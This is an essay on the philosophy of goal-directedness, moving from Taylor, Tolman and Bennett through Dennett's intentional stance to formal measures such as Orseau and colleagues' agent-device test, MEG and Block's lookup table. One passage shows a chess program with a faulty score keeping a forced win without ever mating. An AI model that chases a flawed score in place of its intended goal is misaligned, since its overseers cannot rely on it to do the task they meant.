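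These conditions cover the alchemist, because he can want a stone that does not exist and believe that heating mercury will produce it. But the desire, belief and behaviour must also be connected in the right way. A man may want to wake the household, believe that dropping the breakfast tray would do it, and then drop the tray because he trips on the stairs. His behaviour matches his desire and belief, but he did not drop the tray on purpose.

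Taylor's 1950 conditions for purposive behaviour include a desire and a belief, so they amount to a lenient inner-state criterion. This fits awkwardly with the claim that having a mind consists in pursuing goals, not in something behind the pursuit. The two would be consistent if pursuing goals consisted in acting on desires and beliefs. But then the claim would be of little use to a judge, who would have to establish that a machine has desires and beliefs before she could say that it pursues goals.

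Taylor later abandoned this account and came to think that purpose is probably irreducible. He still defended the notion of purpose, and *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* quotes his complaint that its bad name came partly from "a widespread misconception" of what a purpose is. But if purpose is irreducible, an observer has no list of conditions to check, so Taylor's earlier account is more useful for assessing a machine.

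### Persistence, plasticity and the marble

Other writers still relied on behaviour alone but tried to state the test more carefully. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* (1980) sets out the version that Tolman shared with the philosopher Stephen Pepper. An agent acts with the purpose G if it "persists until" G and is "docile" with respect to G. An agent persists until G if, when its first response does not lead to G, it keeps varying its responses until one does. It is docile if it tends to drop responses that failed before, and so to reach G sooner on later occasions.

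Docility, the ability to learn from experience, is good evidence of a goal, but a system can have a goal without it. A woman who can no longer form new memories may search the same empty drawer for her glasses ten times in an hour. On the tenth search she is still looking for her glasses, even though she has learned nothing from the first nine.

In the 1950s and 1960s, the philosophers of science Richard Braithwaite and Ernest Nagel made plasticity central to goal-directed behaviour. Braithwaite held, roughly, that a system is plastic to the extent that it can reach its goal by different chains of events in different circumstances. A homing pigeon that can get home from a hundred release points is more plastic than one that can get home from only two.

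A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom however often it is pushed up the side, and it takes a different path depending on which side it was pushed up. Its behaviour therefore seems both persistent and plastic, though nobody thinks it is trying to get to the bottom. This is a problem for a test that identifies goals by those two features. It isn't obvious that requiring feedback would exclude the marble either. Taylor paraphrased negative feedback as the effects of an object's behaviour acting back on it to oppose whatever it is doing, and something like this happens to a marble on its way up the side. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, complained that both sides in the dispute had accepted the notion of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds.

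Nagel's solution was to require parts that can vary independently, so that a change in one can make up for a change in another. In a heated room, the temperature and the state of the heater are independent in this sense, because if someone cuts the wire to the heater, the room can get cold while the heater stays off. The marble's position and its tendency to roll back are not independent, because its weight and the slope determine how strongly it tends to roll back from a given distance up the side. The solution works, but it depends on how the system is put together, which an observer who sees only inputs and outputs may not be able to check.

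Waddington proposed a different criterion in his discussion with Kenny and colleagues. He thought that systems have goals if they keep changing and return to their course after a disturbance, as a developing embryo does, but not if they return to a stationary condition. This excludes the marble, but it is too strict because it also excludes a man treading water, who is trying to stay where he is.

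A simpler way to exclude the marble is to test whether it makes detours, as James's frog does. A marble placed in a dent halfway up the bowl will stay there forever, even if the bottom is only an inch away, because it won't climb the low ridge in between. The drawback is that this test also excludes many simple systems with feedback, which never make detours either.

The opposite difficulty arises when a system pursues a goal it cannot reach. Israel Scheffler, another philosopher of science, raised this objection to accounts like Braithwaite's, calling it the problem of the missing goal object. If a cat waits at a mousehole but the mouse died yesterday, no chain of events, from this position or any other, ends with the cat catching it. An account that measures plasticity by the routes that end in success therefore implies that the cat has no goal.

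The natural way to repair the test is to ask what the cat would do if there were a mouse. It would pounce, but it would also pounce on a vole or a ball of wool pulled past the hole, so it is hard to say which of these absent things it is waiting for. For some goals, the question makes no sense. Many people have tried to construct a square equal in area to a given circle using only a ruler and compasses. This is mathematically impossible, so there are no circumstances in which they would have succeeded.

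### Acting because the goal requires it

Charles Taylor (not Richard Taylor) took another approach in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). He held that goal-directed behaviour happens because the goal requires it. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives a compact version. G is an animal's goal if, whenever an action within its powers would soon bring it to G, the animal reliably does that action. For example, an animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would get it food and climb when climbing would.

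Bennett shows that no real animal does everything its goal requires. He could arrange to feed a dog only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession, but the dog won't do this because it doesn't know that doing so will get it fed. He therefore amends the condition to say that an animal with goal G performs an action if it has the information that the action will bring it to G. He calls having such information "registration", and regards belief as a more demanding form of it.

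Taking the animal's information into account also helps with the cat. If the mousehole still smells of mouse, the cat is acting on outdated information, and waiting is what its goal would require if that information were right. But the observer now has two unknowns, the animal's goal and its information, and can often keep a wrong guess about one by changing the guess about the other. A dog that ignores a bowl of meat may not be hungry, or may not have noticed the meat. To find out which, the observer has to watch the dog again with the meat under its nose.

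The marble passes even the amended test in a trivial way. Rolling downhill is the only thing it can do, so it does everything within its powers that leads to the bottom. Bennett needs a further rule to exclude it: a goal explanation is justified only if it covers a class of events that no single mechanical generalisation covers. If one mechanical rule does as well, the mechanical rule wins. For the marble, one law about weights on slopes is enough. (Whether a complete mechanical account of every separate event would remove the goal is another matter.)

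His main example is an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping leopards. Suppose it makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell. The smell usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually takes the animal out of their reach. An observer could describe this as avoiding leopards or as "smell, therefore movement", and both descriptions predict exactly the same events. The second need not mention leopards, since the smell can be defined chemically and the movement by the muscles involved. This is true whether the animal was born with the habit or learned it.

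To decide between the two descriptions, the observer has to find or create cases where they predict different behaviour. For example, the animal might hear a leopard without smelling it, or smell one when its usual movement would take it towards the leopard. If it still gets away, either at once or after a few trials, its behaviour fits the leopard description and not the smell description. Bennett thought that Daniel Dennett had given students of animal behaviour too little guidance of this sort. He added that the observations need not be experiments, because someone who knows what to look for can wait for the right cases to turn up.

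In the 1970s, Larry Wright proposed that an agent does B for the sake of G if B tends to bring about G, and B occurs because it tends to bring about G. He took the "because" to be about causal history. A dog scratches at the back door because scratching has got the door opened in the past. It still scratches for that reason when the house is empty, so the account also covers cases where the goal object is missing. The marble doesn't meet the second condition, since it would roll down a slope just the same if the slope led nowhere in particular.

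The philosopher Mark Bedau used an odd case against Wright's formula. A stick floating down a stream lodges against a rock and creates a backwash that holds it there. The stick goes on creating backwash because it stays there, so by the formula it seems to be making backwash in order to stay put. The formula is also hard to apply in practice. Two dogs may scratch at a door in the same way, one because scratching opens doors and the other because its paws itch, and an observer who arrives that afternoon has not seen the history that distinguishes them.

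### One behaviour, several goals

An observer may be unsure what a system's goal is even if the system passes all these tests. *Theory of Purposive Behavior, Desire, and Belief* considers seven objections to Tolman and Pepper's account, and the only one that succeeds raises this problem. If a law of nature guarantees that G and H always occur together, anything that persists until G also persists until H, but someone can have the goal G without having the goal H. For example, a controller that keeps a sealed tank of gas at a certain temperature also keeps the pressure constant, because the volume is fixed. As long as the tank stays sealed, an observer cannot tell from the controller's successes whether it is for regulating temperature or pressure.

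Usually an observer can distinguish the candidate goals by finding situations where they would lead to different behaviour. Bennett discusses a monkey, Tom, whose call sends another monkey, Sam, running into the trees when a leopard is near. Tom may want Sam to run into the trees, or to believe that there is a leopard. An observer can't tell which if the right response to a leopard is always to run into the trees. Telling them apart would require occasions when a leopard called for a different response and Tom got Sam to respond that way instead. If Tom got Sam to do many different things that had nothing in common except that they suited the presence of a leopard, then what Tom wants would involve leopards. Even so, he might want Sam only to behave suitably, not to believe that there is a leopard.

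In discussion with his colleagues, Kenny joked that Russell's account would make pyjamas the goal of all human activity, but he was making a serious point about cycles. Oxygen circulates between plants, animals and the air, but nothing in that cycle happens for the sake of any stage of it. An observer who picks out one stage of a cycle as the goal has to show that the other stages occur for the sake of that one.

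Charles Taylor's condition distinguishes a goal from an outcome that is merely reliable, because behaviour directed at a goal varies with what would achieve it. Suppose a woman's day reliably ends with her in pyjamas. If getting into them were the goal of her day, she would take opportunities to do it sooner. But if someone leaves a clean pair on her desk at ten in the morning, she will go on working, and if someone hides them at bedtime, she will sleep in a T-shirt. Nothing she does between breakfast and midnight varies with what would get her into pyjamas.

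### The thermostat and the chess program

A thermostat, taken together with its heater, does well on the 1943 scheme. It is active and works by negative feedback, though it is not predictive. It is also persistent, since the heater stays on longer if someone opens a window. Its plasticity is slight because it can only switch on and off. If the heater breaks, the system will not close the window or light a fire. It is not docile either, because it will keep making the same useless response until someone repairs it.

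The observer can also find out more exactly what the thermostat is keeping steady. If the observer tapes a bag of ice to the sensor, the heater will run until the room is stifling. This shows that the thermostat's behaviour is directed at the temperature of the sensor. The room's temperature normally stays steady too because the sensor is in the room.

The thermostat does not satisfy Bennett's rule, because a single generalisation, that the switch closes whenever the sensor is colder than the setting, covers everything it does without mentioning a goal. This is a reason to say that the goal explains nothing extra. The thermostat may still have a goal in the modest sense of a state that its behaviour is directed at keeping. Calling that state a goal is accurate, but the word does not support any further conclusion.

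The chess program is a much better candidate. It changes its moves when the opponent defends differently. It will give up its queen to force checkmate three moves later, which is a detour like the frog's. It predicts the opponent's replies before it moves. It plays on in a lost position, where a win may be as unobtainable as the dead mouse. No short rule linking positions to moves would account for its play as well as "it plays whatever it calculates will lead to a win". A list of the right move for every position would be a mechanical alternative, but it would contain an enormous number of rules.

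A game-playing program pursues its goal only within the game. It will not try to distract its opponent or ask for a draw because of illness, and many traditional programs do not learn from their losses, so they will lose in the same way again.

It is harder to say whether a chess program's goal is checkmate or a high score. In a well-made program, a forced checkmate scores higher than any position without one, and a quicker checkmate scores higher than a slower one, so pursuing the best score means pursuing checkmate. A small fault in the scoring can make the two goals lead to different moves. Suppose the programmer gives every forced checkmate the same top score, however many moves away it is. The program may then keep choosing moves that preserve a forced win without bringing checkmate any closer. This would baffle an observer who thought the program's goal was checkmate, but one who thought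 its goal was a high score would have predicted that it might never finish the game.

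## Weighing a goal explanation against a simpler one

Both observers of the faulty chess program saw the same moves, but the one who thought the program was trying to get a high score predicted them better. Daniel Dennett uses this kind of predictive success as his test for whether a system has goals. An observer assumes that the system is rational, works out what it should believe and want in its position, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. An observer can instead take the physical stance, predicting from the system's material and the laws of physics, or the design stance, predicting from what its parts are supposed to do.

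The intentional stance makes it easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at his head, whereas trying to predict it by tracing the light from the brick to his eye and the signals from there to his muscles is hopeless. The predictions don't have to be certain. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, estimates that treating a chess opponent as rational usually rules out only about 90% of the legal moves, which leaves three in a position with thirty.

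An observer can take the intentional stance towards anything, even a falling stone, but a mechanical law works better for the stone, as it did for Bennett's marble. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) point out in *Agents and Devices* that someone who says the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it follows a parabola, which Newton's laws predict directly.

### Real patterns

To explain what a good goal description captures, Dennett starts with a picture of 900 black or white dots. Listing every dot's colour takes 900 bits of information. If the picture consists of five black bars with some stray dots, a shorter message can describe it: ten rows of ninety dots, each with ten black, then ten white, and so on, except for dots 57, 88 and a few more. Each stray dot makes the message longer, and with enough of them it is no shorter than the full list. For Dennett, a pattern is real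 if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

A sender could cheat by naming the picture "F" and sending only that letter, but the receiver would then need a code book. Dennett points out that if the book has a name for every possible picture of 900 dots, the names would have to be 900 bits long.

He then turns to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly three of its eight neighbours on comes on, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. In principle, someone could build a computer out of about ten trillion such cells and have it play chess against itself. Because the rule determines everything that happens in the grid, an observer who applied it to every cell would never make a wrong prediction. She could instead work out White's best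 move and predict that the cells will soon display it. This will sometimes fail, because the chess program may play badly or a stray cluster of cells may break the machine, but it saves an enormous amount of calculation. Nothing in the grid is hidden, so the goal of checkmate is part of a much shorter description of the cells rather than something additional to them.

### The charge that goals depend on the observer

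Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On the first, whether someone has a certain belief is a fact about her insides, like whether she has a virus. On the second, it is more like whether she has style or talent. A theory that ties beliefs and goals to successful interpretation sounds like the second view, so people may object that it makes goals exist only for those who find it useful to talk about them.

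*True Believers* answers a version of this charge that *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* attributes to the philosopher Robert Nozick. In a passage quoted in *The intentional stance*, Martians who see a stock exchange only as particles use physics to predict the closing Dow Jones average days in advance, without needing to treat anyone as wanting anything. If people have goals only because treating them as having goals is useful for predicting them, then they seem to have goals for us but not for the Martians.

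Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern. A broker who wants to sell can phone, type or shout across the room. The particles move quite differently in each case, and the Martians would predict every case correctly without noticing that the broker is trying to sell in all of them. Dennett's definition of a pattern supports this reply, because it requires only that a shorter description exist, even if nobody needs it.

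Suppose that Brown and Jones both interpret a woman called Ella, and that both predict her well over the years. They disagree about some cases, even about whether she will kill herself. Sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find anything in his mistakes that would improve his theory. Dennett concedes that there may then be no further fact about which of them has described her real beliefs and desires, and that "the choice of a pattern would indeed be up to the observer".

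Some interpretations are still better than others. Astrologers see elaborate patterns in events, but Dennett notes that nobody has got rich by betting on those patterns, though people have by selling them. It is a matter of fact whether a description predicts events better than chance and is shorter than a full list of them. Observers can choose only among the descriptions that do both.

Engel (1995), in *Le patternalisme de Dennett*, objects that the notion of a pattern is too weak and indeterminate for Dennett's purposes, and that Dennett avoids saying how the intentional level is related to the physical ones. Millhouse (2021) proposes asking how hard it is to interpret a physical system faithfully as having a given pattern. If the system has the pattern in a strong sense, a short program can interpret it that way. The chess player in the Game of Life presumably has its pattern in this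 sense, because one fixed scheme determines which clusters of cells stand for which moves. Someone could also match the splashes of a waterfall to the moves of a famous game, but the program would be long because it would need a separate rule for every splash.

### The odds of an agent against a device

Probabilities make this kind of comparison easier to check. Suppose a robot on a grid can move north, south, east or west, and it moves east ten times, towards a lamp. One hypothesis is that its goal is to reach the lamp but it sometimes makes mistakes, so it moves towards the lamp with probability 0.9 and in each other direction with probability 1/30. Another is that it moves at random, with probability 0.25 for each direction. Each eastward move is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6 times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second, so the ten moves together are 3.6¹⁰, or about 366,000, times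 as probable.

Beating random movement is not strong evidence for the goal, because random movement predicts the moves poorly. The rule "always go east", with the same allowance for mistakes, also gives each move a probability of 0.9. The odds between the goal and the rule are therefore even, and would stay even after a hundred more moves east. If the rule allows no mistakes, it beats the goal by 1/0.9¹⁰, or about 2.9 to 1.

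Someone has to move the lamp to tell the goal from the rule. If the lamp is moved due north of the robot, the goal hypothesis gives a northward move a probability of 0.9, while the rule that allows for mistakes gives it 1/30. Each northward move then favours the goal by 27 to 1, and three of them favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. If the robot keeps moving east instead, each move favours the rule by 27 to 1.

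A defender of the rule could change it to "ten moves east, then north". The new rule fits every move so far, but only because he wrote it after seeing them, and he will have to lengthen it whenever the lamp moves again. One remedy is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for each extra bit needed to describe it. Adding an exception that takes twenty bits to state would then make the rule about a million times less probable at the start.

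Orseau and colleagues combined these ideas into a general method. In their terms, a device is a system that the observer describes by a rule from inputs to outputs, and an agent is one that she describes by what it tries to maximise. Let M_d be the probability that the device rules give to the observed actions, averaged over all the rules under consideration and weighted by how plausible each rule was beforehand. Let M_g be the corresponding average for the possible goals. If the observer starts with even odds, then

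P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

To get predictions from a goal, they calculate the best action in each situation and assume that the agent takes it with probability 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate. They also average over possible error rates.

The test case was a triangle moving around a walled grid with four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to what was in front of it and to its own last move, which still allows more than 10¹⁴ rules. An agent could have any of four goals, one for each balloon. The scores below are negative natural logarithms of M_d and M_g, so lower is better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

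| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

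The straight run to the magenta balloon favours the agent explanation over the simpler one by about 940 to 1. The clumsy path to the blue balloon also counts as an agent's, because that balloon is hard to reach by any route.

The experiment never compared the goal of avoiding walls with a simple turning rule, because avoiding walls was not one of the four goals it included. Orseau and colleagues remark that people may be tempted to say that the triangle wants to avoid walls, and that the temptation fades once they see that the rule is enough. The random walk result is also misleading, because the method compares only two explanations. It gives a 92% probability that the triangle was a device, but treating each move as a roll of a fair four-sided die would have predicted the moves better than either explanation, with a score of 138.6.

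In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The devices scored 64.5, where lower is better. Agents with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, and agents that could change goals scored 30.3. The triangle was therefore classed as an agent only because the researchers allowed agents to change goals.

Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the result a subjective probability that includes the observer's background knowledge and biases. Some choice of this kind is hard to avoid even in theory. If a device can be any computer program, some devices will be programs that take a goal and work out the best actions. The best device description is therefore never longer than a goal description by more than the length of such a program. Penalising devices for their running time restores the difference between the two, but it may make everything look like an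 agent, because agents aren't penalised for the time they spend planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by doubling the length penalty on goals, which is reasonable but not required by the theory.

A thermostat's switching rule and its goal are about equally simple to state, so neither explanation has much advantage. The goal explanation has a clearer advantage for the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Although the network can play well without searching ahead, a mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

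### Scoring how well a goal predicts

Instead of choosing between agents and devices, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how well a given goal predicts what a system does. They call their measure maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It has three steps:

1. Choose the decisions to examine and a utility function U, which gives each outcome a number according to how well it meets the supposed goal.
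2. For every possible level of success at U, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Find which of these behaviours best predicts the system's actual choices, and subtract the score for guessing at random.

For a single decision, the behaviours in step 2 have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]),

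where s is the situation, d is an option and E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from taking it. The number β represents how reliably the system picks the better option. When β is 0, it picks at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always picking the best. (For a sequence of decisions, a more elaborate version takes later consequences into account.) If π is the system's actual behaviour and the decision D has |D| options, then

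MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[ Σ_D ( log π_β(D | s) − log(1/|D|) ) ],

where E_π is an average over what the system actually does.

For example, a mouse might have cheese on its left or its right, equally often, and go to the cheese 90% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1. The best β is log 3, or about 1.1, which predicts the same 90%. The average log probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.9 log 0.9 + 0.1 log 0.1 = −0.325, while guessing gives log 0.5 = −0.693. The mouse's score is the difference, about 0.37 nats (a nat is a unit of information based on natural logarithms). A mouse that never misses scores 0.69. One that goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the case MacDermott and colleagues work through, scores only 0.19.

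A mouse that avoids the cheese nine times out of ten also scores 0.37. MacDermott and colleagues defend this score by arguing that such consistent failure is no more likely to be accidental than equally consistent success. They add that anyone who dislikes this result can give a negative score to behaviour that does worse than chance.

The robot's odds of 366,000 to 1 are a similar quantity, with a natural logarithm of 12.8. Both the odds and MEG compare the goal with chance, so MEG has the same weakness. If the cheese were always on the left, a mouse that could only turn left would score the full 0.69, and the formula could not correct for this. In the example, the cheese is on the right half the time, so this mouse misses half the time and scores zero.

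MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent towards it. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the best possible behaviour scored lower, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that a system is aiming at it. They then had a program search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour, and the score for that function stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest target squares, so a goal of reaching only those squares predicted its path better than the broader goal they had optimised the behaviour for.

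The score also depends on which situations a system gets into. Two almost identical systems can have very different scores if a single different move at the start leads them to different parts of the grid. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as proof that the system has none.

### Many goals for one record of choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the computer science term for inferring a goal from behaviour. The program starts with behaviour and has to find the reward, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning it starts with a reward and learns behaviour that earns it. The inverse problem is difficult because far too many rewards fit the same behaviour. For example, a reward that is the same for every outcome fits any behaviour, because no other behaviour would have earned more.

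The problem gets worse if the observer can also choose which beliefs to attribute to the system. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove that for any deterministic system, some combination of a goal and beliefs makes its behaviour the only rational one. The observer can attribute to the system the belief that acting in any other way would end all hope of success. A musical box then counts as a perfectly rational agent that plays its tune because it believes one wrong note would make success impossible. McGregor and colleagues call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for attempts to recognise agents by how optimal their behaviour is, and a challenge for the method of Orseau and colleagues.

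The musical box's goal resembles the cheat with the code book. Stating the goal requires writing out the whole tune, so the goal explanation is no shorter than the mechanical one and predicts nothing more. McGregor and colleagues suspect that explanations of this sort are rarely if ever fruitful. They admit that their theory cannot rank one attribution above another, but a penalty on length can. MacDermott and colleagues offer another remedy: they exclude the system's own actions from the outcomes that the goal can be about. Otherwise every deterministic system would get the maximum score for being directed at its own actions. For the same reason, they say, measuring how far a language model is directed at the text it produces would not be very insightful.

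These remedies do not help much when two short goals fit the same record. MacDermott and colleagues prove that a means can look just like an end. If a system's actions affect next week's outcome only through tomorrow's, the system will score at least as high for being directed at tomorrow's outcome as at next week's. Similarly, a travel agent that has always booked the cheapest flight may be looking for low prices, or it may take whatever is first on a list that the search tool sorts by price. Sorting the list by departure time instead would help show which.

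With enough tests like this, an experimenter could in principle identify an agent's goal completely. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a proof of this by Amin and Singh and lists its assumptions. The experimenter must be able to observe everything and design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and keep exactly the same goal in each new environment. These assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

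*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes replacing the comparison of predictions with a check of whether a system's internal physical states change as they would if they encoded the beliefs of a rational agent with a goal. Several interpretations may still pass this check, since, as McGregor and colleagues observe, there is rarely only one way to treat a system as if it were an agent.

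### The argument that no objective measure exists

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score measures only how well a formal model fits the system. They apply this argument chiefly to MEG, among behavioural measures, and also to methods that look for goals inside a network.

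Some of their examples involve goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for getting it, so a mouse searching for cheese gets the same score as one wandering about. Rajcic and Søgaard say that this makes the definition too permissive, because any agent would count as directed at anything outside its influence. But both mice score zero, so the measure seems to have the opposite fault. It misses the mouse that is searching, just as some older accounts missed the cat at the empty mousehole. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in that grid, so all behaviours tie. But a tie at zero isn't evidence either way, and the remedy is to test the mouse in a grid that has some cheese.

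The problem of granularity is harder to answer. A mouse may want this piece of cheese or any piece, and it may want to eat it now or keep it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An observer can add another condition to any proposed goal, and the behaviour so far will often fit both versions.

A defender of the goal explanation can test many of these questions by experiment. She can swap the cheese for another piece, or for cream cheese, and see whether the mouse still comes. Each test rules out some candidate goals, though no series of tests will rule them all out. The remaining vagueness may be harmless. It may be definite that the mouse is after food and not the way out, even if there is no fact about whether it wants cheddar in particular.

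Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse that wants the same cheese. Each mouse's best move now depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that heads away from the cheese might be bluffing or might just have a poor sense of smell. The causal diagrams behind MEG do not allow this kind of circular influence. Methods from game theory do, but the computation they need grows exponentially. This is a serious practical limit, because AI agents work among people and other agents, but a system may still have a goal that these methods can't measure. Spectators at a chess match know that both players are trying to win, although nobody can calculate the best move in most positions. Rajcic and Søgaard also say that failing to measure a goal is not evidence that there is none, though it may be a sign that the model is inadequate.

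One objection to internal methods is that two systems can have the same goal but realise it in completely different ways, so a detector that works on one may fail on the other. Another is that part of a goal may lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be searching for cheese without any awareness of cheese as such.

Rajcic and Søgaard support this with an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence for a general conclusion. Sorting points into two groups is not obviously a goal in the sense of a state of affairs that a system brings about. The classifiers also read only weights, whereas probes usually read a network's activity while it works.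 And giving a network some points to sort would probably have shown which task it had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that their choice of classifier may explain the failure, although both linear and non-linear classifiers failed.

Their argument shows that a score means little until someone has specified the goal, the outcomes that count, the situations and the rival explanations. A defender can accept this and still call the score objective. A passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to her seat and moving relative to the platform, and neither is a matter of opinion once the reference point is specified. The philosopher Donald Davidson similarly compared rival interpretations of a person to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the problem, because switching scales never changes the forecast for tomorrow, whereas Brown and Jones make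 different bets about Ella. But experiments can decide between attributions because they lead to different bets. The observer's choice is a real difficulty only when rival interpreters keep winning about equally often, as Brown and Jones do.

Rajcic and Søgaard would prefer to put AI agents into realistic simulations and watch for features such as persistence, without assuming that the agents have mental states. They acknowledge that a simulation may soon be out of date, because people keep changing how they use these agents. Another objection is that to persist is to keep trying to bring something about, and an observer needs some idea of what that is before she can tell whether the agent has carried on or started doing something else.

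## Deciding whether the inner workings matter

None of the tests so far requires examining a system's inner workings. That would be a serious gap if two systems could behave alike when only one of them had a goal. They clearly can on a single occasion. In an example from a reading for the course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the movements that make up a throw could, with a different mental cause, be a dance to get ants off. It is harder to say whether two systems could behave alike in every circumstance, including those that never arise, when only one has a goal. A purely behavioural criterion implies that they could not.

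### The role of a desire

Behaviour alone cannot define a belief or a desire, because how either one affects what a person does depends on their other mental states. A man who expects rain, for example, may still leave his umbrella at home. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, credits this objection to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach.

The philosopher David Lewis used this dependence to define mental states together. He started from commonplaces, such as that lack of water usually causes thirst, that the sight of a tap usually causes the belief that there is water, and that the two together usually cause a person to go to the tap. He then replaced the mental words with variables:

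There are an x and a y such that lack of water usually causes x, the sight of a tap usually causes y, and x and y together usually cause going to the tap.

In words, there are two states with these causes and effects, and a person is thirsty if she is in the one that fits x. A serious definition would need far more commonplaces and states. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block quotes Sydney Shoemaker's remark that on one version of functionalism mental terms can in principle be eliminated. The formula shows how, because it no longer contains the words "thirst" and "belief". Defining mental terms this way offers a way around the circularity in Richard Taylor's claim that having a mind consists in choosing and pursuing goals.

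On this view, called causal-role functionalism, a desire is whatever state plays that desire's role. Lewis and David Armstrong identified it with the particular state that plays the role in a given creature, such as some condition of a human brain. Hilary Putnam identified it with the more abstract state of having something that plays the role. The difference is like that between the woman who is treasurer and the office of treasurer. It hardly matters for assessing a machine, because on either version a state of a circuit can be a desire if it has the right connections to inputs, actions and other states.

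The simplest version of functionalism, which Block traces to Putnam, identifies mental states with the states of an abstract computer. For example, a ticket barrier that opens on every second coin has two such states. In state 1, a coin leaves the barrier shut and switches it to state 2. In state 2, a coin opens the barrier and returns it to state 1. These rules fully define both states, so the barrier could implement them with either a metal catch or a transistor.

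Another barrier might contain only a long paper tape that reads "shut, open, shut, open" and advances one place with each coin. Until the tape runs out, the two barriers behave identically. But in the tape barrier, only a scattered set of places on the paper corresponds to "one coin already paid". A behavioural criterion gives both barriers the same description, while a functional criterion can distinguish them.

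### Block's lookup table

Block imagined a conversational machine that works like the tape. His target was the view that intelligence, in the sense of having thought or reason, is the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He had already improved this view on the behaviourist's behalf. "Capacity" covers people who are paralysed or who pretend to be stupid, and he lets the behaviourist assume that "sensible" has a definition free of mental words. The machine works as follows:

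1. A team of programmers lists every exchange that two parties could type in an hour. The list is finite, because people can type only so many strings of letters in that time.
2. They keep the exchanges in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To make the answers convincing, they might give the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the exchanges that start with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
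4. The judge types C. The machine finds the exchanges that start with A, B, C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence. It goes on like this until the hour is up.

A tidier version is a tree. The programmers write one reply to each thing the judge might say first, then one reply to each thing the judge might say next, and so on.

The machine has a sensible answer to everything, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He extends the argument to robots by imagining Martians whose eyes deliver pictures made of black and white dots. Only a finite number of sequences of these pictures can occur in a given time, so programmers could in principle pair every sequence with a suitable movement. The resulting robot would behave as intelligently as a person in every situation, but would do so by looking up each movement.

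Even a very limited table would be enormous. If a travel agent can receive only 100 different messages at each turn and a booking takes 50 turns, there are 100⁵⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰ possible histories. Each history needs its own entry, because the right response to "book it" depends on what came before. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so each atom would have to store 10²⁰ entries. For an hour of ordinary conversation, Block assumes 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities for each, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

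### What an impossible machine can prove

Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because behaviourists were offering an account of what intelligence is, and a counterexample to such an account doesn't have to be buildable. This seems right, although a critic may fairly distrust intuitions about a machine bigger than the universe. Block answers that the intuition comes from how simple the processing is, and the size of the memory doesn't make it less simple.

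The table's size does matter if behaviour is only evidence of thinking. Nobody can build a table with 10¹⁰⁰ entries, so a real agent that copes with fifty turns of unpredictable messages must be working out at least some of its responses. Block's machine therefore counts against the claim that thinking just is behaving in certain ways, but it gives us very little reason to stop judging real systems by varied behaviour.

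Short or predictable tests are less reliable. Block suggests that a program combining small trees of stored replies with the tricks of ELIZA might do as well as an ordinary person who is bored and barely listening. ELIZA, an early program by Joseph Weizenbaum, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock questions. In chess, complete tables exist for positions with seven or fewer pieces. Many programs search for their moves until they reach such a position, then look up the rest. An opponent would see no change in what the program was trying to do.

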